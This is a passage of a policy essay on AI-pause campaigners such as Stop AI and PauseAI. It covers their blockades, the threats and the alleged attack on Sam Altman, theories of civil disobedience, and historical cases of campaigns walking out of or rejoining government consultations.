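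Other groups have since used similar tactics. In August 2026, police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people rallied outside its headquarters. Police arrested about four of them, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors, and said they would release them with a ticket and a court date (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*).

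Threats are different because they frighten people whether or not anyone carries them out. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. One man allegedly threatened to skin the children of Anthropic's staff as punishment for a supposed theft, so not every threat against an AI company comes from someone who wants to halt AI development. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its offices after threats that the authorities attributed to Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI who had just left the group. Stop AI said publicly that he had assaulted a member and that it feared he might get a weapon.

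The worst incident came on 10 April 2026. Federal prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, travelled from Texas to kill Sam Altman, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's offices (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The fire damaged a gate, and nobody was hurt. California prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with two counts of attempted murder (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty, and in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing.

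PauseAI and Stop AI quickly condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member (Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*). PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) disclosed that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The head of the Future of Life Institute called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible". A group has little control over who joins an open chat server, so officials learn more from how it reacts to a dangerous person than from whether one joined. Stop AI's warning about Kirchner therefore counts in its favour.

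### Can fear of extinction justify breaking the law?

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the standard account of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. In his account, protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice and accept the legal consequences to show that they still respect the law as a whole. Rawls thought civil disobedience was justified only against a clear and serious injustice, and normally only after lawful appeals had failed.

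| Rawls's condition | The blockade of OpenAI in February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Public | Met. Members announced through a megaphone what they were doing. |
| Nonviolent | Met. They sat down in front of the door. |
| Accepting the penalty | Mostly met. They admitted the acts, and Kaufmyn served her sentence, but Reichstadter allegedly breached a court order. |
| Last resort | Doubtful. |
| Clear and serious injustice | Disputed, because it depends on how dangerous AI is. |

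Kaufmyn gave the best evidence that the blockade was not a last resort. After her conviction, she said the group was turning from company executives to City Hall, because politicians are "the ones that need to stop those companies". The Anthropic blockade of November 2026 is harder to defend as a last resort, because by then Congress had a bill to ban superintelligence, and a week earlier four organisations had sued five AI developers under California's unfair competition law (Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)).

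Someone who expects extinction within three years would answer that the bill has little chance of passing and the lawsuit could take longer than that. Rawls accepted that some cases might be so extreme that people had no duty to try lawful methods first. But his examples were injustices that anyone could recognise, such as a law banning a religion, whereas people who share values can disagree completely about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

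Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, discussed a closer parallel in the 1980s, when protesters were trying to keep American nuclear missiles out of Europe, many because they thought the missiles made a catastrophic war more likely. Dworkin distinguished breaking the law because a policy is unjust from breaking it because a policy is dangerously unwise. He accepted that people who think a policy is dangerously unwise might break the law to make the majority think again. But he found it very hard to justify forcing the majority to give in by making the policy too expensive or disruptive to continue, because the majority has its own view of what is safe. A sit-in outside a closed office passes this test fairly easily, but a blockade that kept engineers out for a month would probably fail it.

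Campaigners can reply that risking people's lives without their consent is an injustice and not just bad policy, but the strength of that reply depends on how large the risk is.

More recent philosophers have loosened Rawls's conditions. Kimberley Brownlee, in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), argues that what matters is a sincere effort to communicate, and that protesters need not give notice or welcome punishment. Candice Delmas goes further in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), defending some disobedience that is secret, evasive or even forceful. Daniel Markovits argued in 2005 that disobedience can correct a failure of democracy by making a legislature reconsider something it has neglected. His argument is the most useful to an institution, because officials can respond by considering the neglected issue. Like Fung's defence of pressure to secure fair deliberation, it is much weaker once a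 legislature has properly considered the demand.

None of these theories treats the strength of a person's fear as enough to justify breaking the law. According to the federal complaint, Moreno-Gama had written about "our impending extinction". If believing in extinction were enough to excuse padlocking an office, it would be hard to explain why it did not also excuse throwing a petrol bomb. Nonviolent campaigners can answer that their forecast might be wrong, and that a killing based on it could not be undone, whereas police can cut a chain in minutes. Whatever rule institutions apply to these campaigners must also apply to their opponents, who could chain up PauseAI's office just as sincerely.

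### What disruption does to public support

A person who breaks the law to prevent a disaster also needs some reason to think that doing so will help. In six experiments published by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff in 2020, participants supported a movement less when its members used extreme tactics, such as blocking a highway, than when they protested moderately. Participants thought the extreme tactics were immoral and identified less with the protesters who used them.

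That result concerns the movement whose members misbehave. Other groups in the same cause may benefit from the comparison, which sociologists call a positive radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in 2022, in two online experiments with 2,772 people on animal rights and climate change. Participants who read about a faction using radical tactics became more supportive of a moderate faction, which seemed more reasonable by comparison. Reading about a faction with radical demands did not have this effect.

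The best field evidence on how disruptive protest affects public opinion comes from Britain. In November 2022 members of Just Stop Oil, a climate group, climbed gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway, and stopped traffic on several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth. Support for climate policies did not change measurably. The study had no comparison group, and a UN climate summit took place during the same weeks, so the protests may not explain all of this small rise.

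Violent protest is worse at winning public support than nonviolent protest. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza used a survey that was under way when riots broke out in Barcelona in 2016. People interviewed afterwards were 12 percentage points less likely to support the 15-M movement, which had campaigned against austerity. Omar Wasow found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near nonviolent American civil rights protests. Wasow also used rainfall, which keeps people indoors, to estimate the effect of riots in 1968, and found that the violence had moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans.

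These studies apply only partly to AI. A moderate group gains from a radical one only if people can tell them apart. Most Britons had heard of Friends of the Earth, but few people know PauseAI, and its name is easy to confuse with Stop AI's. Someone who first learns of the movement from a report about a blockade may blame both groups. But a blocked office annoys far fewer people than a blocked motorway, so the backlash should be smaller, and the publicity may be too. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at Stop AI's press conference on the day Kaufmyn first appeared for trial.

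PauseAI might therefore gain or lose a little from Stop AI's blockades, and nobody has good evidence that the blockades would make the public more favourable to a halt. There is stronger evidence that violence loses public support. That evidence comes from riots, but voters are unlikely to be more sympathetic to an attack on one man.

### Judging the act and hearing the argument

Suppose Stop AI blocked the entrance to a ministry and MPs invited its leaders to testify the following week. Other groups would conclude that a blockade gets a hearing faster than a petition. But if MPs reacted by refusing to hear anyone who wanted a halt, they would also exclude PauseAI and ControlAI, which had nothing to do with the blockade. Any reckless activist, or any opponent of a halt willing to stage an incident, could then shut down the debate.

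Courts should decide whether campaigners broke the law and what the penalty should be, while committees should decide whether to hear their argument, using the same criteria as if nobody had broken the law. A committee that had planned a session on AI security should still hold it on the planned date. If a blockade makes members realise that they have never examined the case for a halt, they should hold a hearing open to everyone with evidence on it, without reserving places for the blockaders.

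A conviction for trespass should not disqualify a witness who knows something useful, though a committee can often hear the same argument from someone who has not broken the law. Threats are different, because other witnesses may be afraid to share a room with the person who made them. A committee could exclude that person from the hearing and still read their written submission. OpenAI made a similar distinction after the attack on Altman, when it called robust debate an important part of a healthy democracy and said there was no place for violence against anyone, on either side (KRDO).

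San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, responded to the attack by asking the nation to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Campaigners should take the point seriously. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Stop AI press conference that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". He was calling for nonviolent action, but people usually think they may use force against a gunman. But officials can't treat the warning of extinction itself as incitement. Pho reported that Anthropic gave investors much the same warning, telling them that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

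The rule is hardest to follow in a criminal trial, where defendants may want the court to judge their argument too. Kaufmyn planned to rely on necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Stop AI said her trial would be the first in which a jury of "normal people" considered the threat of extinction. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for the defence. The Israeli news site ynet reported in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) that the jury did not accept that the fear justified the offence.

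The verdict provides almost no evidence about whether AI is dangerous. In California, a defendant who pleads necessity must have faced an emergency and had no adequate lawful alternative. Jurors could believe everything Russell said and still doubt that a chain on a closed office would prevent anything. A more symbolic blockade is easier to defend as civil disobedience but harder to defend as necessity.

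Other judges have kept such arguments out. In April 2026 the judge in Elon Musk's civil case against OpenAI told lawyers that Russell could not testify about extinction or catastrophe (NTD, *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*, 2026). In England, two Just Stop Oil supporters sprayed orange paint on the Radcliffe Camera, a historic Oxford building. According to Just Stop Oil (2026), the judge ruled before their trial that they could not use the defences that their act was proportionate or that they believed the owner would have consented. Judges have good reason to exclude these arguments, because a dozen jurors deciding whether one person trespassed are badly placed to settle national policy, and another jury might reach the opposite conclusion a month later.

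A court can fairly set aside a campaign's argument about AI only if another institution will consider it. A judge who tells a defendant that extinction is a matter for Parliament is relying on Parliament to consider it. The British government has still not consulted the public on whether frontier development should continue, and a British judge who said this to members of Stop AI would be sending them to a Parliament that has so far offered them short debates and stock replies.

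Courts can reasonably consider motive when sentencing. In a 2006 case about protesters who broke into a British airbase before the Iraq war, the judge Lord Hoffmann described a kind of bargain in which protesters act with restraint and accept the penalty, and the authorities in return show restraint and take conscience into account. Kaufmyn's seven days in jail fit that bargain reasonably well. So do the sentences of seven people who blocked San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge in a 2024 protest over Gaza. They received 30 days and a $1,000 fine, and prosecutors dropped the more serious felony charges (AP's *Felony charges dropped against Golden Gate Bridge protesters* (2026)). Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*, condemned Kaufmyn's imprisonment on behalf of a human rights group. A fine alone might well have been enough for a chain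 that inconvenienced hardly anyone, but she had turned down an offer to protest legally a few feet away.

British courts have been much harsher. Roger Hallam, who helped to plan the M25 protests, received five years in prison, which the Court of Appeal reduced to four. Sentences like that may deter some people from blocking roads, but a campaigner who faces years in prison for a sit-in also has more reason to act in secret.

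Any restrictions a court imposes should also leave people free to campaign through politics. The order against Kaufmyn keeps her away from OpenAI but lets her go to City Hall, where she plans to lobby the city's supervisors. The supervisors cannot stop frontier training, but they can question her in public and decide whether to take her argument to the state legislature.

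## Why do campaigns walk out, and what brings them back?

Wynd Kaufmyn plans to lobby City Hall, which would take her into official politics after a blockade and a jail sentence. Campaigners also leave official politics, and some have walked out of a consultation they had gone to court to obtain.

A campaign that takes part may influence the result, but if it loses, its presence makes a decision it opposes look fair. Staying away lets it keep its demand intact, but companies and officials then settle the details without it. Young's activist would often stay away. Most real campaigns have had to judge each offer separately, and groups with the same goal have often reached different decisions.

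### What is a seat worth?

Sherry Arnstein had advised the American government on involving residents in the renewal of poor city neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) she ranked the kinds of participation officials offer on a ladder of eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people over or correct their attitudes. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people may learn about a plan, comment on it or advise on it, but officials still decide. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, are the only ones that give residents real power over the decision. Arnstein reproduced a French student poster that conjugated the verb "participate" from "I participate" through to "they profit".

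Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation helps a campaign see how much power officials are offering. A consultation on frontier AI would be on the fourth of its eight rungs, however courteous the officials were. The ladder is a worse guide for officials, because it treats the top rung, citizen control, as the goal. Arnstein was writing about residents who would have to live in the neighbourhoods they were planning. A halt to frontier AI development would affect everyone, so giving PauseAI control over that decision would take it away from everybody else.

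For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson studied what 53 American groups achieved by challenging those in power between 1800 and 1945. He distinguished two kinds of success. A group won "acceptance" if its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate spokesman, and "new advantages" if the people it spoke for got what it asked for.

| | Won new advantages | Won none |
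|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| **Not accepted** | Pre-emption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Gamson found that four-fifths of the accepted groups also made gains, compared with about a fifth of the others. Co-optation was rarer than activists tend to fear. But strong groups may have won both acceptance and gains because they were strong, so the figures don't show that accepting a seat would help a weak group. Gamson also found that groups trying to get rid of their opponents hardly ever succeeded, which is discouraging for Stop AI, since it wants governments to disband the leading AI companies.

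*Green States and Social Movements* (2003), by John Dryzek, Christian Hunold and three colleagues, compares environmental movements in Norway, Germany, Britain and the United States. Norway's government funded environmental groups and gave them places on its committees. The groups gained steady, moderate influence, but few critics remained outside these arrangements. West Germany gave its movement little access to policymaking in the 1970s, and the movement organised mass protests and set up its own research institutes, whose ideas later changed government policy.

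Dryzek and his colleagues argue that every state has tasks it can't neglect, such as keeping order, defending itself, keeping the economy growing and retaining public support. Joining official bodies is worthwhile for a movement that can connect its aim to one of these tasks. Otherwise officials will offer it meetings and small concessions, and the movement will have less energy for building support outside.

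British ministers think that a halt to frontier AI would conflict with economic growth and that falling behind would weaken national security. In its draft bill, ControlAI tries to reverse the security argument by defining superintelligence as a threat to the state. If ministers accepted that definition, the theory would favour working closely with them, but at present it favours keeping a strong base outside government. The theory is easier to apply to past movements than to a new one, because a new campaign may have to work with ministers before it can persuade them that its aim serves one of their own.

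### Greenpeace and the British nuclear consultation

In 2003 the British government decided against new nuclear power stations for the time being, and promised the "fullest public consultation" before any change of policy. It consulted on energy from November 2005 and backed new reactors the following July. Greenpeace, which had sent in its views, then asked the High Court to overturn the decision.

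In February 2007 Mr Justice Sullivan ruled that a government consultation challenged by Greenpeace was unlawful, even though his test required something to have gone "clearly and radically wrong", according to the case report *Greenpeace Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v Secretary of State*. Monckton Chambers, which included one of Greenpeace's barristers, explains in *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007) that the consultation paper contained no proposals and too little information for an intelligent response. The paper also misled people about the position of the government's advisers on radioactive waste, whose draft report came out two weeks after the consultation closed.

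Greenpeace wanted the judge to quash the government's decision on nuclear power, but he only declared it unlawful, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *Greenpeace v. Secretary of State for Trade and Industry*. Ministers had to consult again. Tony Blair, then prime minister, said the ruling "won't affect the policy at all". The new consultation opened in May. In July, three months before it closed, Blair's successor, Gordon Brown, told the Commons that "we have made the decision" to continue with nuclear power. Both remarks appear in Greenpeace's *Government nuclear consultation reaches submission deadline* (2007).

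Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, WWF and Green Alliance withdrew in September. They called the rerun "a public relations stitch-up" and said it avoided discussing the cost of nuclear power, the waste it would create and how little it would do to cut carbon emissions (The Ecologist's *New nuclear consultation a 'sham'*). The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament also left, according to the environmental news site edie.

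On 8 September the research company Opinion Leader ran meetings for members of the public in nine places. Neil Crumpton of Friends of the Earth complained in The Ecologist's *'Sham' consultation records 46 per cent in favour of nuclear power* (2007) that "we were never able to put our side of the case across." Greenpeace also complained about the meetings to the Market Research Standards Board, which polices the industry's code of conduct.

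The Market Research Standards Board's ruling partly supports the campaigners. Opinion Leader had shown environmental groups early drafts of the handouts, but gave them only three days to prepare for a workshop on them. The groups later had five days to comment on a revised version and never saw the final one. The government department that had commissioned the meetings decided how to deal with their last comments, and it had already said it leaned towards new reactors. The board found some of the material misleading or unbalanced, and ruled that Opinion Leader had not taken reasonable steps to avoid leading people towards a particular answer. Green reports in *Nuclear power consultation 'flawed'* that the board dismissed four other complaints.

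By then the ruling could change very little, because ministers had already confirmed their support for new reactors in January 2008. Research Live's *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach* reports that they did not think the criticism undermined their decision. Greenpeace had won a second consultation and a finding that part of it was biased, but it had not changed nuclear policy.

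The groups kept some contact with the government. WWF hosted a speech by Brown on cutting carbon emissions that November, about two months after it left the consultation (World Nuclear News' *Brown goes green*).

Greenpeace had returned to talks on nuclear power by February 2013, when it attended a regular forum of officials and nuclear opponents, chaired jointly by an official and a campaigner. According to the minutes from DECC (2013), then the energy department, Crumpton presented a plan for running Britain's electricity system without nuclear power by 2030. Officials accepted that some of their own scenarios also included no new reactors, but said these would cost consumers much more. They agreed to pass his paper to the ministers and officials responsible.

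The energy minister Baroness Verma came to the same meeting and asked how to rebuild trust over nuclear waste. Campaigners told her that people had begun to trust the search for a place to bury existing waste, but that the government had broken that trust by planning reactors that would produce more. The following month ministers approved a new nuclear power station at Hinkley Point. The campaigners had come back without getting the decision they wanted, but they gained regular access to officials and occasionally to a minister.

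That access later narrowed. In May 2026 Greenpeace, Stop Sizewell C and others objected that officials from DESNZ, the present energy department, would no longer discuss "settled policy matters" at the forum (minutes in DESNZ, *NGO Forum*, 2026). The officials replied that campaigners had had years to debate these policies and could still write to ministers, go through their MPs or answer consultations. The campaigners carried on with the rest of the agenda. A government can reasonably stop debating whether to build a power station once it has paid for one. It would have a weaker case for calling frontier AI settled, because each new model could change the facts ministers had based their decision on.

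### The French debate on nanotechnology

Between 2002 and 2005, French public bodies put €193 million into Minatec, a research complex in Grenoble for nanotechnology, which means engineering materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. They held no public debate first. A small local group, Pièces et Main d'œuvre, campaigned against the project and what it saw as the rule by experts behind it.

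A national debate finally opened in October 2009 at the request of seven ministries. The independent National Commission for Public Debate (CNDP) planned 17 meetings around the country. Pièces et Main d'œuvre called for a boycott and sabotage. It quoted a motto that it attributed to sociologists at France Telecom, "Faire participer, c'est faire accepter" ("getting people to take part means getting them to accept"; Pièces et Main d'œuvre, 2009).

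The accusation had some basis. In its *Rapport d'activité 2009/2010* (2010), CNDP says that a public debate should make the final decision acceptable, because everyone will have been able to speak and be heard, but that a debate is no place to negotiate the decision, let alone make it. Most democrats would find this aim respectable, but to people who thought the government had already chosen nanotechnology, it looked like an admission that the debate was for show.

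Friends of the Earth France took part at first. Its October 2009 submission demanded a moratorium on both research and sales (Les Amis de la Terre, 2014). It warned against a "truncated" debate that covered health and the economy but left out surveillance, patents and how far people have a right to alter nature. The organisers published the submission as one of 51 such statements, so the demand for a halt was on the record from the start.

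At many of the nanotechnology debates, protesters clapped, whistled and threw paper balls until nobody could speak. In Marseille, the organisers tried for more than half an hour to hold a discussion, then moved to a private room and broadcast it from there, according to Chemistry World's *Protestors have caused the public to be banned from nanotechnology debates*. Les Amis de la Terre had withdrawn from the debates on 13 January 2010, complaining that the important questions were not being asked. Chemistry World noted that the Marseille panel included three people from defence and a toxicologist, so the organisers were covering at least some of the subjects the group had raised.

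The organisers also asked people to sign a promise not to disrupt, and made the last meeting invitation-only. Pièces et Main d'œuvre's *Révélations* (2010) mocked them for inventing a public debate without a public. In all, 3,216 people attended, though the organisers had hoped for at least 10,000 (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le gouvernement s'engage*). Each security measure made the protesters' charge more believable, but the protesters had made some of the measures necessary. They also denied a hearing to people who wanted one, including others who wanted a moratorium. A campaign's right to boycott a meeting does not entitle it to stop everyone else from holding one.

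Another large environmental federation, France Nature Environnement, wanted a partial moratorium and stayed to the end. It praised the commission's work, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Espoirs et malheurs de la démocratie sanitaire*. Pièces et Main d'œuvre thought such groups had made themselves inaudible and challenged its readers to remember anything the groups had contributed.

France did not impose a moratorium, but it did require companies to declare the nanomaterials they produce, import or distribute. A ministry mentioned this requirement when an MP asked what the government had learned from the debate (Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 79816*). But Parliament had set the goal in August 2009, two months before the debate opened, so neither the groups that stayed nor those that left can take much credit for it.

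Hardly any of the fiercest opponents came back. A permanent forum on nanotechnology opened in 2013, with companies among its sponsors. By then, public interest had faded and Pièces et Main d'œuvre had turned to other targets. That April, activists disrupted the first of a planned series of meetings on synthetic biology, and the organisers cancelled the rest.

### Germany's search for a nuclear waste site

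In 1977 the government of Lower Saxony chose a salt dome at Gorleben, a village near the East German border, as the site for a national nuclear waste centre. Local farmers and anti-nuclear activists fought the plan for decades, often by blocking the trains that brought waste to a store nearby. In 2013 the federal parliament passed a law restarting the search nationwide. Exploration at Gorleben stopped, but the site remained a candidate.

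The law also set up a commission to review the new procedure and propose criteria for choosing a site. The commission sat from 2014 to 2016, with two seats reserved for environmental organisations. Many opponents objected that parliament had asked for their views only after passing the law. They also thought a search that still included Gorleben could easily end there, and some did not want to sit with people who had spent years defending the site.

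BUND, the German branch of Friends of the Earth, joined. The anti-nuclear network .ausgestrahlt, Greenpeace and the citizens' initiative from the Gorleben area refused. The environmental foundation Deutsche Umweltstiftung took the second seat.

Sixteen politicians sat on the commission, but only the eight scientists and eight representatives of social groups could vote on its report. BUND used its seat to argue about safety criteria and the public's legal rights. The commission proposed regional conferences and a national oversight board that would include randomly chosen citizens, and parliament adopted both. In 2016 BUND's representative, Klaus Brunsmeier, voted against the final report, partly because it had not ruled out Gorleben. He had spent two years improving a procedure without endorsing it, which is good evidence that campaigns can take part without consenting.

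In 2020 the federal company running the search excluded Gorleben on geological grounds. The groups that had refused to join the commission got what they most wanted. But BUND could claim some of the credit too, because the company's criteria grew out of the commission's work. There might have been no new search without the long protests, and Gorleben might have remained a candidate under different criteria. Some veterans of the Gorleben protests took part in public conferences on the search in 2021.

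Germany had a great advantage over Britain because it had decided in 2011 to close all its nuclear power stations. Opponents could therefore help find a place for the waste without making it easier to produce more. British campaigners had no such assurance, and at the meeting with Verma they said there would be no progress on old waste while new reactors were on the agenda.

PauseAI would be in the British position if ministers asked for its help with safety tests while training continued. An interim halt would remove the difficulty while it lasted, and campaigners who now refuse to discuss tests might then agree to help.

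### Extinction Rebellion gets an assembly

Extinction Rebellion launched in Britain in 2018. It demanded that the country reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2025, and that the government set up a citizens' assembly on climate and be led by the assembly's decisions. In April 2019 its supporters blocked roads and bridges in central London for more than a week, and police made over 1,000 arrests.

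Two months later, six committees of the House of Commons announced a citizens' assembly on climate change. In the same month Parliament changed the law to require net zero by 2050. Climate Assembly UK brought together 108 people over six weekends in the first half of 2020 and asked them how Britain should meet the 2050 target.

Extinction Rebellion said this was not the assembly it had demanded. The members recommended a tax on frequent flyers, but they had been asked how to meet a 2050 target, 25 years later than the movement wanted, and their conclusions were only advisory. The organisers could reply that Parliament had just voted for 2050 and that the assembly would be more useful working out how to get there. That was a sensible reason for the question, but the question left people who thought 2050 would be too late with nothing to argue for inside the assembly.

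Parliament took up a version of the movement's idea without treating the movement as a partner, which Gamson would probably have called partial pre-emption. Supporters of Extinction Rebellion then helped to draft the Climate and Ecological Emergency Bill, which the Green MP Caroline Lucas introduced in September 2020. The bill provided for a new assembly with an earlier and wider task, but it never became law.

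Pull the Plug, which has roots in Extinction Rebellion, may have asked for binding assemblies on AI because the climate assembly showed that a government can hold an assembly and still control both the question and the result. Ministers who offered the group an assembly on how to use AI safely would be making the same kind of offer that Extinction Rebellion turned down.

### Testing the conditions for a return

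Campaigners in these disputes made many of the same complaints, which suggest six conditions that might bring them back. They want a halt to be a possible outcome, ministers to keep the decision open, and independent people to run the process. They also want enough time and money to take part, a reply that the government is obliged to give, and freedom to keep protesting. The first three conditions varied enough between the cases to allow a rough comparison.

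| Forum | Could it consider the main demand? | Was the decision still open? | Who ran it? | What did opponents do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear rerun, 2007 | Yes | Hardly | The government and its contractor | Most large environmental groups left |
| British nuclear forum, 2013 | Only as a discussion | No | An official and a campaigner as co-chairs | Attended |
| French nanotechnology debate | Only as a discussion | Partly | An independent commission | Some stayed, some left and some disrupted it |
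| German waste commission | Yes, by proposing changes to the law | Partly | Members from opposing sides | Some joined and some refused |
| Climate Assembly UK | No | No, Parliament had set the date | Independent organisers | Extinction Rebellion rejected its limits |

Including the campaign's demand in the remit seems to matter a good deal, and its absence explains most of Extinction Rebellion's objection. But including it is not always enough to keep campaigns involved. Environmental groups walked out of the 2007 British consultation even though respondents could say no to new reactors.

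Campaigns walked out of the 2007 consultation mainly because they thought ministers had already decided. Campaigns in France and Germany made the same complaint, and it is the most consistent reason for leaving. Yet Greenpeace later joined a forum where it had no realistic chance of reversing the policy. This may be because officials wanted different things from the two processes. In 2007 ministers needed a consultation to make their decision lawful and respectable, so Greenpeace could hurt them by leaving. Nobody was going to use the later forum to justify building a power station, so Greenpeace could attend without seeming to approve of anything.

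Independent organisers did less than one might expect to keep campaigners involved. France's CNDP was independent and suffered the worst disruption, while British campaigners attend a forum that the energy department largely controls. Independence probably matters most in preparing information for the public. If an outside body had made the final changes to the 2007 handouts, Greenpeace would have had much less to complain about. A commission like the CNDP would not satisfy people who objected to decisions made before it became involved.

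None of the cases shows a group returning because somebody paid its costs. But three days to prepare comments on technical handouts is an obstacle for a small organisation, and Norway's experience suggests that public money draws groups in. It may also make them reluctant to criticise whoever pays. A government that wanted PauseAI to take part could let an independent body cover travel and research costs, on the same terms for every small group, and publish the payments.

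A duty to respond is harder to assess, because no government in these cases promised campaigners a full answer by a fixed date. French ministers took about two years to announce what they would do about nanotechnology, which must have encouraged people who thought the debate was pointless. But Extinction Rebellion wanted much more than a reply. It wanted the government to obey an assembly. A guaranteed response might bring back a group like Greenpeace but make no difference to one that wants a binding decision.

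Campaigners kept their freedom to protest in every case, so that freedom can't explain why some left and others stayed, though it may still be necessary for them to take part. BUND could hardly have taken its seat if that had meant giving up demonstrations against Gorleben. The promise that French organisers asked people to sign was much less restrictive because it only ruled out disrupting the meeting itself. Officials can fairly ask for such a promise, provided they don't also ask campaigners not to protest elsewhere.

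Five forums are too few to establish a rule, and they are well known partly because somebody walked out. Plenty of campaigns must have stayed in dull consultations that nobody wrote about. The comparison still gives officials a reason to start with the remit and with what ministers say in public, since better organisers or more money will not fix a process if campaigners think its outcome is already decided. After Brown's remarks about nuclear power, ministers had to hedge every mention of it until the consultation finished, and it would have been better if they had started in February.

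### PauseAI UK, inside and outside

The British government has not opened an official process on halting frontier AI development, so AI campaigns there have not had to decide whether to leave one. Most of them lobby and protest at the same time. In June 2026, PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, published an account of the group's past year that described how it does both.

In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed PauseAI's open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a commitment on AI safety. Google had not given the AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, but a few months after the letter it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Miller mentions this sequence without claiming that the letter caused the change, and Google may have had other reasons. If the letter did help, it won the kind of gain Gamson counted, though one far short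 of a pause.

The group's other work with legislators had mixed results. It had proposed Iqbal Mohamed's December 2025 debate and drafted some of the speeches, and he later tabled one of its amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. But only two MPs and one peer came to its film screening in Parliament in October. In February 2026 it helped run a conference in the European Parliament, whose speakers included Brando Benifei, an architect of the EU's AI Act.

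Outside Parliament, PauseAI joined Pull the Plug that month for a march past the London offices of AI companies. PauseAI promised that the march would be legal and that organisers would work with the police. It asked the head of every AI company to agree in principle to pause if all the others did and independent auditors checked, and said Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already agreed. The campaigners ended the march with their own assembly, where people discussed their fears and hopes for AI, and possible safeguards.

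French opponents of nanotechnology had also invited people to their own "real public debate" in Paris on the night of the official closing session (Pièces et Main d'œuvre's *A Paris le 23 février 2010, La CNDP annule son pseudo-débat* (2010)). Such meetings let people speak more freely than an official forum might, but attendees are self-selected.

PauseAI UK's marches give MPs a reason to take its calls, and its meetings with MPs give marchers something to do afterwards. The two also conflict, because MPs are more likely to back a modest law than a pause. On 23 June PauseAI UK (2026) invited volunteers to Parliament to ask for a bill that would make AI companies legally liable when their models enable severe harm. The invitation explained liability and did not ask MPs for a pause.

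Miller calls a liability bill the most useful law Britain could realistically pass in the short term. He admits that a campaign has strong short-term incentives to water down its demands, and thinks a name like PauseAI is a safeguard because nobody can forget what the group wants. The name is only a partial safeguard, because ministers could still pass a liability law, thank PauseAI for its help and present the result as their answer to public concern about AI. Gamson would not have called that pure co-optation, because PauseAI would have gained something, but people could stop discussing a pause. To prevent this, the group could put its demand for a pause in writing at every meeting, even when the meeting was about something else.

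PauseAI UK also has few resources for a larger role. Twelve people signed up on the web page for the day in Parliament, compared with about 300 who marched in February. The organisation ran on about £100,000 a year, and its international parent would fund it only until the end of June. By 11 June, Miller had raised about £5,000 towards the next year. The surge of sign-ups in September may have eased this, but a government could still unintentionally exhaust the organisation by opening three AI consultations at once.

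Miller hopes for 10,000 dedicated volunteers who could press every MP to support an AI bill, or for a march of a million people after a serious accident. The group would act as a lobby in the first case and as a mass movement in the second. Dryzek and his colleagues would advise it to prepare for both, since a lobby without public support is easy to ignore. But after a serious accident, ministers might suddenly see AI as a threat to the state itself, and would then want to talk to people who had already worked out what a halt would involve.

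If ministers opened a forum on frontier AI before any such accident, the campaigns would probably split, as Germany's did. PauseAI UK already supports measures short of a pause and might well join a forum that could also discuss one. Pull the Plug would want to know whether the result was binding. Stop AI would have little reason to join a forum that might allow training to continue. Officials should not treat the groups that joined as speaking for those that refused. They could send the refusers each draft, invite them again before the final report, and publish their objections alongside that report whether or not they came.

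The British government would also have to deal with Jonathan Reynolds's statement ruling out a national law, which campaigners could quote just as Greenpeace quoted Blair. Ministers can admit that they have a view, but to persuade campaigners that the forum could make a difference, they would need to say before the first meeting what evidence would change it.
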